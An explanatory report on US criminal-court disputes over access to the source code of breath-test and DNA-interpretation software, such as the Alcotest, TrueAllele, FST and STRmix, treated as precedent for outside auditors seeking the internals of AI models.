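# Source-code disclosure disputes in US criminal courts as a precedent for auditors' access to the internals of AI models

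## What is asked for, and the rules US courts apply

Source-code disclosure disputes arise in US criminal cases when prosecutors rely on the output of a computer program and the defendant asks to inspect its source code. Defendants have made such requests since the 2000s, first for breath-alcohol testers and later for software that interprets mixed DNA samples. Companies behind such software have responded that the code is a trade secret, meaning business information that is valuable because it is kept secret and that the law protects from misuse. An AI auditor, meaning a person or body outside the developer that examines an AI system and reports on it, may get the same response when asking to see the internals of a commercial model. Courts have dealt with defendants' requests for nearly two decades, but it is less clear how much of what they decided applies to auditors.

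The defendant mainly wants source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program. The auditor may want model weights, the learned numbers that, with a small amount of code, determine what an AI model does. Nobody can read weights line by line as an engineer reads code. The auditor may also want the training data (the texts, images or other examples used to calculate the weights) and the internal logs (the developer's records of how it trained and tested the model and what the model did in use).

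### Why mixed DNA needs software

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. Each variant found at a locus is an allele. Everyone inherits two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and sometimes the two are identical. The laboratory copies these short stretches of DNA many times, measures their lengths and plots the result as a row of peaks. Blood from one person gives at most two alleles per locus, and an analyst can compare that profile directly with a suspect's.

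A swab from a gun is harder to interpret because several people may have touched it. Judge Bove (2026), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, explained that if three alleles turn up at one locus, one person may have left two and another the third, or three people may have left one each. Two contributors may also share an allele, so that one peak stands for both. In its 2024 review *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the problem to overlapping fingerprints, where it may be unclear which ridge belongs to which print.

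Small quantities of DNA add chance errors. Laboratories needed thousands of cells in the 1990s but can now work from a few skin cells, and the copying process is erratic at that level. An allele that a contributor carries may fail to appear (drop-out), or an allele from a contaminating fragment may appear although no contributor left it (drop-in). Copying also produces stutter, small false peaks next to the real ones, which can hide or mimic the alleles of someone who left little DNA.

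When a DNA test can miss alleles, the absence of a suspect's allele no longer rules the suspect out. The analyst has to calculate how probable the observed peaks are under every combination of contributors that could have produced them. With several contributors there are too many combinations to work through by hand, so probabilistic genotyping software does the calculation with a statistical model. In Hunter Anderson's case, the Pennsylvania State Police laboratory found several people's DNA on a gun but could not determine whether any of it was Anderson's. The police then sent the profiles to Cybergenetics, a private firm in Pittsburgh, whose program TrueAllele returned a figure of 11.5 trillion.

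### The likelihood ratio

That figure is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. A ratio above one counts against the suspect, and a ratio below one counts in the suspect's favour. Courts sometimes misstate it. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a leading ruling for defence access to TrueAllele, the New Jersey Appellate Division described it as the probability that a given person was a contributor, compared with the probability that someone else was. The ratio actually compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, not how probable the hypotheses are. The probability that the suspect touched the gun also depends on the other evidence.

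A single locus can show how a program's assumptions affect its answer. *Verifying likelihoods for low template DNA profiles using multiple replicates* (Steele, Greenhalgh and Balding, 2014) sets out the terms for the simplest case. The suspect carries alleles a and b, and the crime sample comes from one person and shows only a. Let p be the frequency of a in the population and D the probability that a single allele drops out. This example ignores drop-in.

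If the suspect is the source, then b dropped out and a did not, which has probability D(1 − D). If someone else is the source, that person may have two copies of a (probability p²), and a will then show unless both copies drop out, so with probability 1 − D². Or that person may have one copy of a and one of any other allele (probability 2p(1 − p)), in which case the other allele must have dropped out and a must not: D(1 − D) again. Hence

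LR = D(1 − D) / [p²(1 − D²) + 2p(1 − p)D(1 − D)]

For an allele with a frequency of p = 0.1 the results are:

| Drop-out probability D | Data if the suspect is the source | Data if an unrelated person is the source | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0118 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.0900 | 0.0261 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0525 | 4.8 |

The sample is the same in every row. When drop-out is very rare, the missing b is hard to explain if the suspect is the source, so the ratio falls below one. The missing b matters little if drop-out is common. The ratio reaches one at a D of about 0.012 and never passes 5 at this locus, however high D goes. But the software multiplies the ratios from the many loci in a profile. Five loci like this one would give about 0.42 at the lowest D in the table and about 2,400 at the highest. Changing D, a number inside the program, can therefore turn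 weak evidence in the suspect's favour into fairly strong evidence against them.

Working programs are more refined than this. *Lab Retriever* (Inman, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) describes an open-source program that sets the chance of losing both copies of an allele at half of D², because laboratories see this happen less often than D² predicts. In this example, with D = 0.5, the correction only lowers the ratio from 4.76 to 4.65. Lab Retriever's users enter D themselves, so they can see it and vary it. Other programs don't give users this control. STRmix, which public bodies in New Zealand and Australia developed, estimates drop-out from the heights of the peaks. The more a program estimates automatically, the more an outsider who doubts its answer needs to know about its model and code.

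To test how much settings matter in real cases, Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, ran 154 pairs of samples from Portuguese police casework through three programs. They changed one setting at a time: the treatment of drop-in, the height at which a peak counts as real, or the handling of stutter. Most likelihood ratios moved less than tenfold, but a few moved more than 10,000-fold. In the most extreme case, STRmix gave 3.8 billion under one model of drop-in and about 0.00000002 under another. Results for that case still differed widely when the team repeated it several times with the same settings. They attribute this to the program's random sampling, which had not run long enough to settle, a problem that longer runs can fix. An expert trying to trace an odd result would therefore want the settings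 and run records as well as the code.

A likelihood ratio reported in casework has no correct answer to check it against. NIST concluded that no sample has a "single, true likelihood ratio", since analysts assign the number using differing models and assumptions. But a program can be tested on samples of known composition, as Steele and colleagues did by diluting a volunteer's DNA. A correctly calculated ratio can never exceed one divided by the probability that a random person has the same profile. With 500 picograms of DNA, their program gave exactly that maximum. With 15 picograms and a single run, it gave just under a million, about a millionth of the maximum, and eight repeat runs brought the result within a factor of two. A ratio above the maximum would show that the program was faulty without anyone reading its code. Good results on one volunteer's DNA are weaker evidence of how the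 program handles a three-person mixture, though, and NIST warned against applying overall reliability figures to a particular case. Much of the litigation is about whether tests of this kind make it unnecessary to read the code.

### Frye and Daubert

US judges screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Under the Frye test, named for a 1923 federal appeals decision, a judge considers whether the method is generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court considered whether that test still applied in federal courts, as the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, recounts in *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*. The Court replaced it with a broader inquiry. Under Daubert and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge considers whether the method is testable, how often it errs,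 what standards govern its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and how widely its field accepts it.

The side that offers the evidence must show that it is more likely than not reliable. A 2023 amendment wrote that burden into Rule 702 because many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to those rules. The bar is still not very high, since reliability is a lower standard than correctness. Bove found TrueAllele "reliable enough".

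States choose their own test for admitting expert evidence. New Jersey's courts applied Frye to DNA software in 2021. By March 2025, in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, trial judge Lemieux (2025) was assessing the DNA program STRmix on a list of factors close to Daubert's.

Under either test, the parties can dispute whose acceptance counts. The New Jersey Appellate Division treated computer science as one of the relevant disciplines, while the Third Circuit looked only to forensic DNA identification and declined to require software engineers to agree. The choice matters a great deal because a geneticist may be satisfied with good test results even when a software engineer regards unreviewed code as a gap in the proof.

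### Discovery, subpoenas and trade secrets

A defendant who wants the code needs a rule that requires someone to hand it over. The usual route is discovery, the exchange of material between the parties before trial. In federal cases, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers material the prosecution team possesses and imposes extra duties concerning expert witnesses. The Constitution separately requires prosecutors to disclose evidence in the team's possession that favours the defence, including anything that undermines an expert's theory. If a private firm holds the code and the prosecutor has never had a copy, neither duty clearly covers it.

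In federal criminal cases, parties can seek material held by outsiders through a Rule 17 subpoena, a formal command to produce named items. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the case about President Nixon's tapes, the Supreme Court required a party who wants documents before trial to show that they are relevant and admissible and that the request is specific. A 2016 petition to the Court argued that *Nixon* had left open whether this strict standard applies to a defendant who subpoenas a third party. The justices declined to hear the case, but the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal criminal rules, cited the petition as a forceful statement of the arguments for reform.

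Lower courts have since applied Rule 17 differently. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2026) reported in May 2026 that judges in some districts read the rule so narrowly that subpoena practice hardly exists. Some judges required certainty that the items would be admissible, while others required only that this be likely. Some held that the rule covers only trials, which would prevent a defendant from subpoenaing code for the pretrial hearing where the judge decides whether the software is reliable.

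The committee's proposed amendment would adopt the standard "likely admissible" and would allow subpoenas for sentencing, suppression, detention and revocation hearings, and for other evidentiary hearings, including Daubert hearings, if the judge agrees. The committee rejected a looser wording, "likely to lead to" admissible evidence, which would have helped an expert who hopes to find a fault in the code but cannot yet name one. The amendment is not yet law. The Standing Committee (2026), which oversees the drafting committees, recommended in its report for September 2026 that the federal judiciary's policy-making body approve it and send it to the Supreme Court.

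A firm asked to disclose its source code can claim trade-secret privilege, a right to withhold information in court even when it is relevant. It can do so even if the software is patented. Cybergenetics has patented TrueAllele, but the patent documents do not disclose the source code. The privilege has limits. New Jersey's statute, for example, denies it where secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

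Courts that order disclosure usually also issue a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material under set conditions, with penalties for breach. The order may exclude anyone who works for a competitor, keep the code on a single stand-alone computer, limit its use to the case, and require the parties to file papers about it under seal. These terms determine how useful the inspection is, because an expert who may only read the code on a screen and copy lines by hand will learn less than one who may run it.

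Both devices presuppose a court that can compel disclosure. An AI developer does not need a privilege to turn an auditor away, because it can refuse unless a contract or statute requires it to give access.

### Admitting the evidence and disclosing the code

Whether a jury may hear the TrueAllele figure is a separate question from whether the defence may see the code. Courts conflate the two because the most common argument for access is that nobody can judge the software's reliability without seeing the code. The New Jersey Appellate Division accepted that argument and made access part of the Frye hearing. Bove rejected it: "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device." On this view, the judge at a Daubert hearing needs to know whether the defence could test the program, and complaints about fairness should be raised under the discovery rules.

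The answers can differ in practice. In *United States v. Ellis*, another TrueAllele case from Pennsylvania, a federal district judge let defence experts review the code under a protective order. That case ended in a guilty plea, so the Third Circuit never reviewed the order. When the Third Circuit later refused to exclude Anderson's DNA evidence because the defence lacked the code, it was applying Rule 702, and it did not hold that discovery rules could never require disclosure. The distinction may not help defendants much, given that Bove called the request a "fishing expedition".

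A proposed federal rule on AI evidence has the same limit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules worried that an AI system's faults might be hidden in the program. Its draft Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert witness. The party offering the output would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side. The text of the draft does not require anyone to hand over code, weights or training data. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the rule further before advancing it, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

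### Which rulings bind

A US court must follow the decisions of the courts above it in its own system, on the point those courts decided. Any other ruling is persuasive authority, whose reasoning a judge may adopt or ignore. State and federal courts are separate systems, and each federal appeals court binds only the federal courts of its own region, which for the Third Circuit includes New Jersey. A defendant who asks for TrueAllele's code in federal court in Newark must therefore contend with Anderson, while a defendant in state court there can rely on Pickett. Neither judge has to follow the other's appeals court.

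An opinion's weight also depends on whether it is precedential. The New Jersey judges approved Pickett for publication, which makes it a precedent for the state's trial courts. Lemieux's ruling is marked "not for publication" and comes from a trial court, so no other judge has to follow it. Bove's opinion in Anderson adopted nearly all the reasoning of a 2021 Sixth Circuit decision on STRmix, which the Third Circuit did not have to follow. It declined to follow a non-precedential 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling after finding that the trial judge in that case had held no Daubert hearing and that the appeal judges had relied on a draft report whose final version dropped one of the passages they cited.

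A binding ruling applies only to the question the court decided. Pickett gives a defendant access when the state offers expert testimony that rests on novel DNA software and the defendant shows a particular need for that access. In Anderson, the appeal judges applied the abuse-of-discretion standard to the decision to admit the evidence, asking whether the trial judge had stayed within the range of reasonable choices. Another trial judge, with a different record, might order more disclosure and also be upheld on appeal.

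An auditor who wants to examine an AI model is usually not a party to any case, and no one is offering the model's output to a jury. Neither ruling binds a court, a regulator or a developer in that situation, so an auditor can cite them only for their reasoning, much of which concerns a defendant's liberty and a prosecutor's burden of proof.

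## 2008 to 2017: the first inspections of breath-test and DNA software

### State v. Chun and the Alcotest

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court decided whether prosecutors could keep using the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester from Draeger Safety Diagnostics. In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent is guilty of drunk driving on that number alone. Twenty defendants from Middlesex County argued that nobody could trust the number without examining the machine's source code.

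Draeger, the maker of the Alcotest, at first refused to disclose the code under any circumstances. Michael Patrick King, a retired judge appointed by the court to hear the evidence, proposed a protective order and invited the company to join the case, but it declined. King concluded that he could treat the refusal as evidence against the machine. Without the code, he had to rely on black-box testing, in which technicians feed the device samples of known alcohol concentration and check the readings. After four months of hearings, he found the Alcotest reliable, and Draeger then asked to join the case.

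In April 2007, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent *State v. Chun* back for an analysis of the breath-test software, because constitutional rights were at stake and the manufacturer, Draeger, had joined the case, which made an inspection possible. The justices still saw "rather considerable force" in the argument that how a machine works hardly matters if it reads known samples correctly. Their order limited the analysis to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath results.

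The court wanted a single independent software house to review the code. The two sides could not agree on one, and King felt ill equipped to choose, so each side hired its own. The defendants hired Base One Technologies, according to DUI Central's *Breathalyzer Software Revealed*, a defence lawyer's blog post. Base One reported that the code would not pass US industry standards and consisted mostly of general algorithms, which in its view left little to protect as a trade secret. Draeger hired SysTest Labs, according to the *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, an account sympathetic to the defence. SysTest also found the code badly written, but saw no sign that anyone had meant to falsify results.

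One complaint in the same account is that SysTest looked only for malicious code. That is hard to reconcile with the court's opinion, according to which Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the one error that could put a wrong result on a driver's report.

The error occurred when a driver gave a third breath. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. Two breaths normally give four readings, but if these differ too much, the machine prompts the driver for a third breath, which brings the total to six. It should then report the lowest acceptable reading, cut to two decimal places. But the programmer had set aside memory for only four readings, and the overflow corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

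Suppose a driver's first breath gives readings of 0.095 and 0.096, the second 0.081 and 0.079, and the third 0.083 and 0.082. The first breath's readings are well above the others. The lowest acceptable reading is 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07, below the limit. With the error, it would instead report 0.081 as 0.08, and the driver would be guilty.

The inquiry brought three other features of the software to light:

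- An algorithm compensated for ageing fuel cells, which read too low. When the machine detected ageing, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one.
- The infrared result was not a plain average. The software averaged the first two readings, then averaged the result with each later one, so the final reading counted for half the total and the one before it for a quarter.
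- Someone had switched off a function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error.

Neither software house noticed the fuel-cell adjustment. The court learned of it only when Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The defendants argued that an adjustment hidden for so long suggested there were others. They also pointed out that Draeger had sold the Alcotest as a machine with two independent measurements, although it used one to correct the other. The justices agreed that this undercut the marketing, but they still trusted the machine because it had read known solutions correctly. In many tests, the fuel-cell reading was also higher than the infrared one, which would not happen if the software simply raised the lower reading to match the higher.

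The justices also accepted the averaging method, because the last air to leave the lungs best reflects the alcohol in the blood. They ordered the shutdown function restored, though most experts thought that a machine malfunctioning seriously would freeze rather than print a false result. The defence expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the justices treated most of these as matters of style.

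### Results already obtained

The court had the state recalculate the Alcotest results from the faulty software instead of throwing them all out. This was possible because the printed report listed all six readings correctly even when the overflow produced a wrong final figure. Prosecutors had to calculate the correct figure with a formula that Shaffer supplied and the court revised, and put the calculation in evidence.

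A different fault, a deliberate setting, required recalculation of the far more common two-breath tests. New Jersey had long required two breath results to agree within 0.01 percentage points. In 2003 a trial judge misdescribed that tolerance in a way that doubled it. Thomas Brettell, who ran the state's forensic laboratory, knew the judge's arithmetic was wrong, but the state still had Draeger reprogram the machine with the wider range, partly to reduce the number of third tests. The change deprived some drivers of a third test that might have cleared them.

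For pending cases, the justices told prosecutors to average the four readings and check that each was within 0.005 points or 5 percent of the average, whichever was greater. In one of the court's examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. The average is 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The 0.080 reading falls outside that range, so the state could not use the report to prove that the driver was over the limit.

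The court also required that only the manufacturer make later changes to the source code, that each report show which software version had produced it, and that the state give public notice of revisions. The judges in Pickett later cited Chun as a case where outside review "revealed significant source code errors". Only one of the four main issues that the 2008 court examined, the overflow, could produce a wrong report.

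### Foley: testing in place of the code

Pennsylvania's courts took up the same question for DNA software in the case of Kevin Foley, a state trooper charged with killing John Yelenic, a dentist, at Yelenic's home in 2006. Foley lived with Yelenic's estranged wife. DNA from a fingernail was mostly Yelenic's, with a small share from someone else. Cybergenetics reports that the laboratory's manual analysis gave a match statistic of 13,000 for Foley, while TrueAllele gave 189 billion on the same data. Another expert calculated 23 million.

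The highest figure is more than 14 million times the lowest, which on its face is a good reason to ask how the program works. Cybergenetics attributes the difference to how much of the data each method used. The manual method didn't use the peak heights or the victim's known DNA profile, while TrueAllele used both. That plausibly explains a large difference, but it doesn't establish that 189 billion was correct.

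In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin J. Foley* (2009), Foley challenged the DNA evidence under the Frye test in the Indiana County Court of Common Pleas. The court admitted the evidence, and the jury convicted him of first-degree murder. On appeal, he argued that TrueAllele was novel and not generally accepted. The Pennsylvania Superior Court disagreed in 2012, according to Midpage's case summary, *Commonwealth v. Foley*. It treated TrueAllele's method as a refinement of the product rule, the long-accepted practice of multiplying probabilities across loci, and saw no legitimate dispute over the method's reliability.

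The judges in Foley reasoned that scientists can validate a computerised process without public access to its source code. They pointed to studies of TrueAllele in peer-reviewed journals, and added that nobody could sell the program if it were available for free. That objection applies to publishing the code, but a defendant usually asks only for a confidential inspection by one expert, which leaves the firm free to go on selling its product. Trial judges in Pennsylvania later relied on Foley to refuse requests for the code, even though it was a ruling on whether the jury could hear the evidence, not on a discovery request.

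### Chubbs: the code as a trade secret

*The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), a California Court of Appeal case usually called Chubbs, dealt with a direct request for source code. Prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs in 2012 with murdering a 17-year-old girl in Long Beach in 1977. One laboratory had found a DNA profile matching his that would occur in about one in 10,000 African Americans. Cybergenetics then analysed the sample with its TrueAllele software and reported a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion, meaning that the DNA evidence was that many times more probable if it came from Chubbs than if it came from an unrelated Black person. His lawyer said that the DNA was the only evidence against him and that she could not cross-examine TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, without the code.

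Cybergenetics offered instead to run a limited set of the defence's own test data and show defence experts the results on a TrueAllele computer. It would not hand over a working copy of the program, which it licensed to laboratories for $60,000. The trial judge thought the code unnecessary for deciding whether TrueAllele was generally accepted, but held that Chubbs needed it to confront the witnesses against him. Perlin brought an encrypted copy of the code to court. The judge was willing to issue a protective order but warned that the trial would reveal some of the code. The prosecution then refused to hand over the code, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

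The appeals court reversed that decision. It applied a test from civil cases, under which a party seeking a trade secret must show in specific terms that it is relevant and necessary to the case before the court considers whether a protective order would be enough. Chubbs argued that California's statute for criminal cases offered the owner a protective order and a closed courtroom but did not let it refuse disclosure. The judges thought it made no sense to force a company to disclose a secret that nobody had shown was needed.

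The judges found that Chubbs had not met the test. His expert, Allan Jamieson, declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but did not explain how he would use it. Perlin had argued that access was unnecessary because reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines would yield nothing meaningful and the company disclosed its method and mathematical model. The defence already had the patents, published articles and operating manuals. The judges added that the right to confront witnesses applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material beforehand.

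The demand for specifics is hard for a defendant to meet, because an expert who has never seen a program's code can't name the fault in it. But an expert can still say what kind of fault to look for and how it would change the program's result, which Jamieson did not do. The opinion is also unpublished, and California's rules generally bar courts and parties from citing it.

By 2021 police and prosecutors had used TrueAllele in more than 850 criminal cases, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Even the government laboratories that ran the program did not have its source code.

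### The hidden function in New York's FST

New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program for analysing mixed DNA samples, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and for years resisted requests for its code. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, a gun-possession case in Manhattan, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence access to the code under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, reviewed the code.

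Adams found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. At each locus, the program added up the population frequencies of the alleles in the sample. If the total exceeded 0.97, it left that locus out of the calculation. In its brief in Pickett, Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, concluded from the review that the program the laboratory used in casework did not appear to follow the method tested in its validation studies. Upturn also concluded that the errors appeared to favour the prosecution.

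Dropping a locus can favour someone even though the program ignores it for every suspect, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two people left DNA on an object, and one locus shows alleles a, b and c, with population frequencies of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18. These total 0.98, so FST would drop the locus. All other alleles together have a frequency of 0.02. Each copy of an allele has a 0.1 chance of dropping out, and there is no drop-in.

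Start with the probability of this result if two unrelated people left the DNA. They carry four allele copies between them. The chance that a random copy is an a and shows up is A = 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45. For b it is B = 0.27, and for c it is C = 0.162. The sample will show exactly a, b and c if all four copies show up and one allele is there twice, or if three different ones show up and the fourth copy drops out. Adding up the possible arrangements gives

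12ABC(A + B + C) + 24ABC × 0.1 = 0.208 + 0.047 = 0.256

Suppose the suspect has one copy of allele a and one of a rare allele that the sample does not show. If the suspect contributed, allele a must have shown up (0.9) and the rare allele must have dropped out (0.1). The other person must have had b and c (2 × 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.108), and both must have shown up (0.81). The product is 0.0079, and dividing it by 0.256 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.031 at this locus, which is strong evidence in the suspect's favour. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

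| Suspect's alleles | Data if the suspect contributed | Likelihood ratio at this locus | Effect of dropping the locus on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | 0.587 | 2.3 | divides it by 2.3 |
| a and b | 0.257 | 1.0 | almost none |
| a and an allele not in the sample | 0.0079 | 0.031 | multiplies it by 32 |

The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so leaving one out is the same as setting its ratio to 1. If the other loci give a combined ratio of 50, the jury hears 50 when the program leaves this locus out. For the suspect in the last row, including it would lower the ratio to about 1.5, which is close to no evidence.

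The imbalance arises because the function removes loci where the alleles in the sample are so common that about 96 percent of people carry no others. A match at such a locus is only weak evidence that a suspect contributed to the sample, but a mismatch is strong evidence in the suspect's favour, which the function can delete. The first row of the table shows that the function can also help a suspect, though by much less.

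This arithmetic does not prove that anyone meant to tilt the results. When the common alleles take up nearly all the probability, the frequency left for the rest is very small, and a small error in it can distort the ratio. A programmer might reasonably want a safeguard against that, but the laboratory would then have needed to disclose the safeguard and validate the software again with it in place.

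*The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) examined 439 samples from the city's own validation study and found that 104 triggered the function. The program dropped data in those 104 samples, but its conclusion did not necessarily change. For people whose DNA was not in a sample, the function pushed results towards wrongly including them. Adams was a co-author, so the study was not independent of the original review.

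The medical examiner's office defended FST's results. It replaced the program with STRmix at the start of 2017 and presented the switch as a move to newer technology. In Pickett, the New Jersey Appellate Division said instead that the review had proved the software unreliable and the city had to eliminate it. The order of events fits either explanation, since the switch came after Adams's review but before the public could see the code.

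Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Public release let researchers outside the case run the program themselves. The digital-rights group EFF later cited a case of this kind, without naming the program, as one in which a court allowed public scrutiny after a defence team found serious flaws.

In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that the trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a Frye hearing. The laboratory that built FST was its only user, and it had relied on its own studies and on approval from a state forensic body. The court did not accept these as a substitute for acceptance by outside scientists. It found the judge's error harmless in light of the other evidence, so the ruling did not help Williams. The court did not decide whether FST was reliable, because that was a question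 for the Frye hearing.

### The STRmix miscodes in Queensland

In March 2015 a Brisbane newspaper, the *Courier Mail*, reported that Queensland authorities had confirmed a coding fault in STRmix. The fault affected 60 criminal cases, and the laboratory issued new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. Several groups that supported Corey Pickett's request for TrueAllele's code cited the episode, and their accounts differ. Upturn wrote that the fault had produced incorrect results in at least 60 cases. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote that independent researchers had found it. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that analysts discovered the errors after STRmix "was forced to reveal its source code".

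The developers, STRmix (2021), published a rebuttal within two weeks of the ruling. They said that the laboratory's own analysts had noticed the Queensland fault while using the program, and that it had changed the result in only some of the 60 cases. The laboratory amended 24 statements before the cases came to court, and the ratio changed slightly in some and not at all in others. Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion, so the reported result may stay the same when a fault changes a very large ratio. The newspaper had noted that the old and new ratios appeared identical in the Joan Ryther murder case, which the developers took to be the best known. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 in which the fault had occurred.

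They also listed how people had found all 14 known faults in released versions of the program. People found three by noticing an odd result in use, and the other 11 by parallel calculation, which means working out the program's intermediate results separately and comparing them. Outside experts had inspected the code three times without finding a fault that affected its performance, although some faults were present at the time.

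These figures come from the developers, who have an interest in showing that testing is enough. But the developers specify who found each group of faults, while the briefs mostly rely on a single newspaper report, so the developers' account of the Queensland fault is more convincing.

The critics have a stronger example in *State v. Fair*, a Washington State prosecution. Adams had reviewed the STRmix code under a protective order, and he testified that the review taught him things that were important for understanding how the program worked and that he could not have learned from any other source. The judge wrote that Adams had found potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developers replied that Adams had not said this, and the testimony they quote confirms it. His answers still support giving experts access, because a review can explain how a program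 behaves even if it finds no fault.

### What the inspections caught and missed

The FST case is the best evidence for the value of reading source code. A validation study covers only the version of the program that was tested, so if the laboratory later changes the program, the study no longer describes what runs in casework. FST's extra function did not crash the program or produce absurd numbers, so users had no reason to look for it. The Alcotest's overflow was also hard to find by testing, because it required a third breath and a particular reading as the lowest of six. A routine check against a known solution would seldom produce that combination.

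Experts can also miss important details when they read code. Two software houses overlooked the Alcotest's fuel-cell adjustment, which its programmer then described in court. An inspection is therefore likely to achieve more if the reviewer can question the programmers and consult the design documents and change history. Testimony also revealed the wider breath-test tolerance. Draeger had built in that tolerance at the state's request, so a reviewer who compared the code with the request would have found that they matched.

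Parallel calculation, which found most of the STRmix faults, requires knowing the model and seeing the intermediate values, although it is often grouped with testing. An outsider who has only the final likelihood ratio cannot do it. The Matthews study also required a program to run. Adams could find the function by reading the code, but measuring its effect meant running hundreds of samples.

The Alcotest's most damaging failure after 2008 was in its calibration, not its code. The court in *Chun* had approved machines that State Police coordinators calibrated by a set procedure, and required them to recalibrate every six months. One coordinator, Marc Dennis, skipped a required thermometer check. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the omission made the results unreliable, which cast doubt on more than 20,000 breath tests. Six years later, in *State v. Zingis*,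 the court was still working out how drivers could challenge old convictions, with the help of a 370-page report and a 180-page spreadsheet of calibrations and solution changes since November 2008.

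## 2017 to 2021: State v. Pickett and the right to inspect TrueAllele

Just after 10 p.m. on 16 April 2017, two police officers in an unmarked car in Jersey City saw two men walk up to a group and fire handguns. The shots killed Jimmy Gregory, 19, and wounded a ten-year-old girl sitting in a car. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks. News 12's *Men accused in Jersey City double shooting that killed teen, injured girl* (2017) reported two days later that both men, then 21, had pleaded not guilty.

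Police retraced both routes and found a .38 revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's and a .45 pistol along Ferrara's. The laboratory could interpret two DNA samples from the mask by ordinary methods, and Pickett was the main contributor to both. The swabs from the guns and another sample from the mask did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver and the mask, and did not link Ferrara to any sample. The prosecution already had two police eyewitnesses and a conventional DNA result for the mask, so TrueAllele mainly added evidence tying Pickett to a gun.

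### The request for the code

No New Jersey court had ruled on TrueAllele, so prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing, which trial judge Patrick Arre opened in April 2019. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, testified for two days, and prosecutors submitted binders of validation studies and of rulings from other states. Pickett's lawyer withdrew before cross-examining him. The public defenders who took over the case wanted to see the program first. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, they asked for:

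- the source code of the TrueAllele version used in Pickett's case, with every third-party library, toolbox, plug-in and framework it relied on
- the engineering documents describing how Cybergenetics developed, deployed and maintained that version, including those recommended by standards bodies
- the complete record of the validation studies: input data and settings, output, analyses and notes, communications about design and results, false inclusions and exclusions, crashes and bugs, and software version numbers
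- communications and logs about the TrueAllele work in Pickett's case, including requests for technical help, bug reports, corrective actions and software updates
- the state laboratory's file on the case, with its notes, control samples and raw electronic data

Source code is only one item on this list. Most of the others would help a reviewer learn what the program was supposed to do, how it had failed before and what Cybergenetics had changed since.

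### What the experts disagreed about

Perlin argued that scientists find out whether a program works by testing it, a view he later summarized in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* as "Lawyers read, scientists test." In a 78-paragraph declaration, he told the court that the code was immaterial to a criminal case. Cybergenetics had published its method, supplied more than thirty validation studies and publications, and let people try the software online without buying it. He also said that at least ten other groups had developed similar programs and that the code would be valuable to them.

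Perlin also argued that reading the code was impractical. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of MATLAB code, and he estimated that a reader would get through ten lines an hour. That comes to 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work.

The defence expert was Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who had found the undisclosed function in New York's FST program. His 24-page declaration dealt mainly with whether the code carries out the published method correctly, a question that Perlin's studies did not address directly. Software engineers answer that question through verification and validation, which means checking that a program matches its specification and serves its purpose. Adams therefore wanted the requirements, design descriptions, build instructions, test results and bug records as well as the code. He pointed out that a system like TrueAllele has dozens or hundreds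 of parameters that each affect the result.

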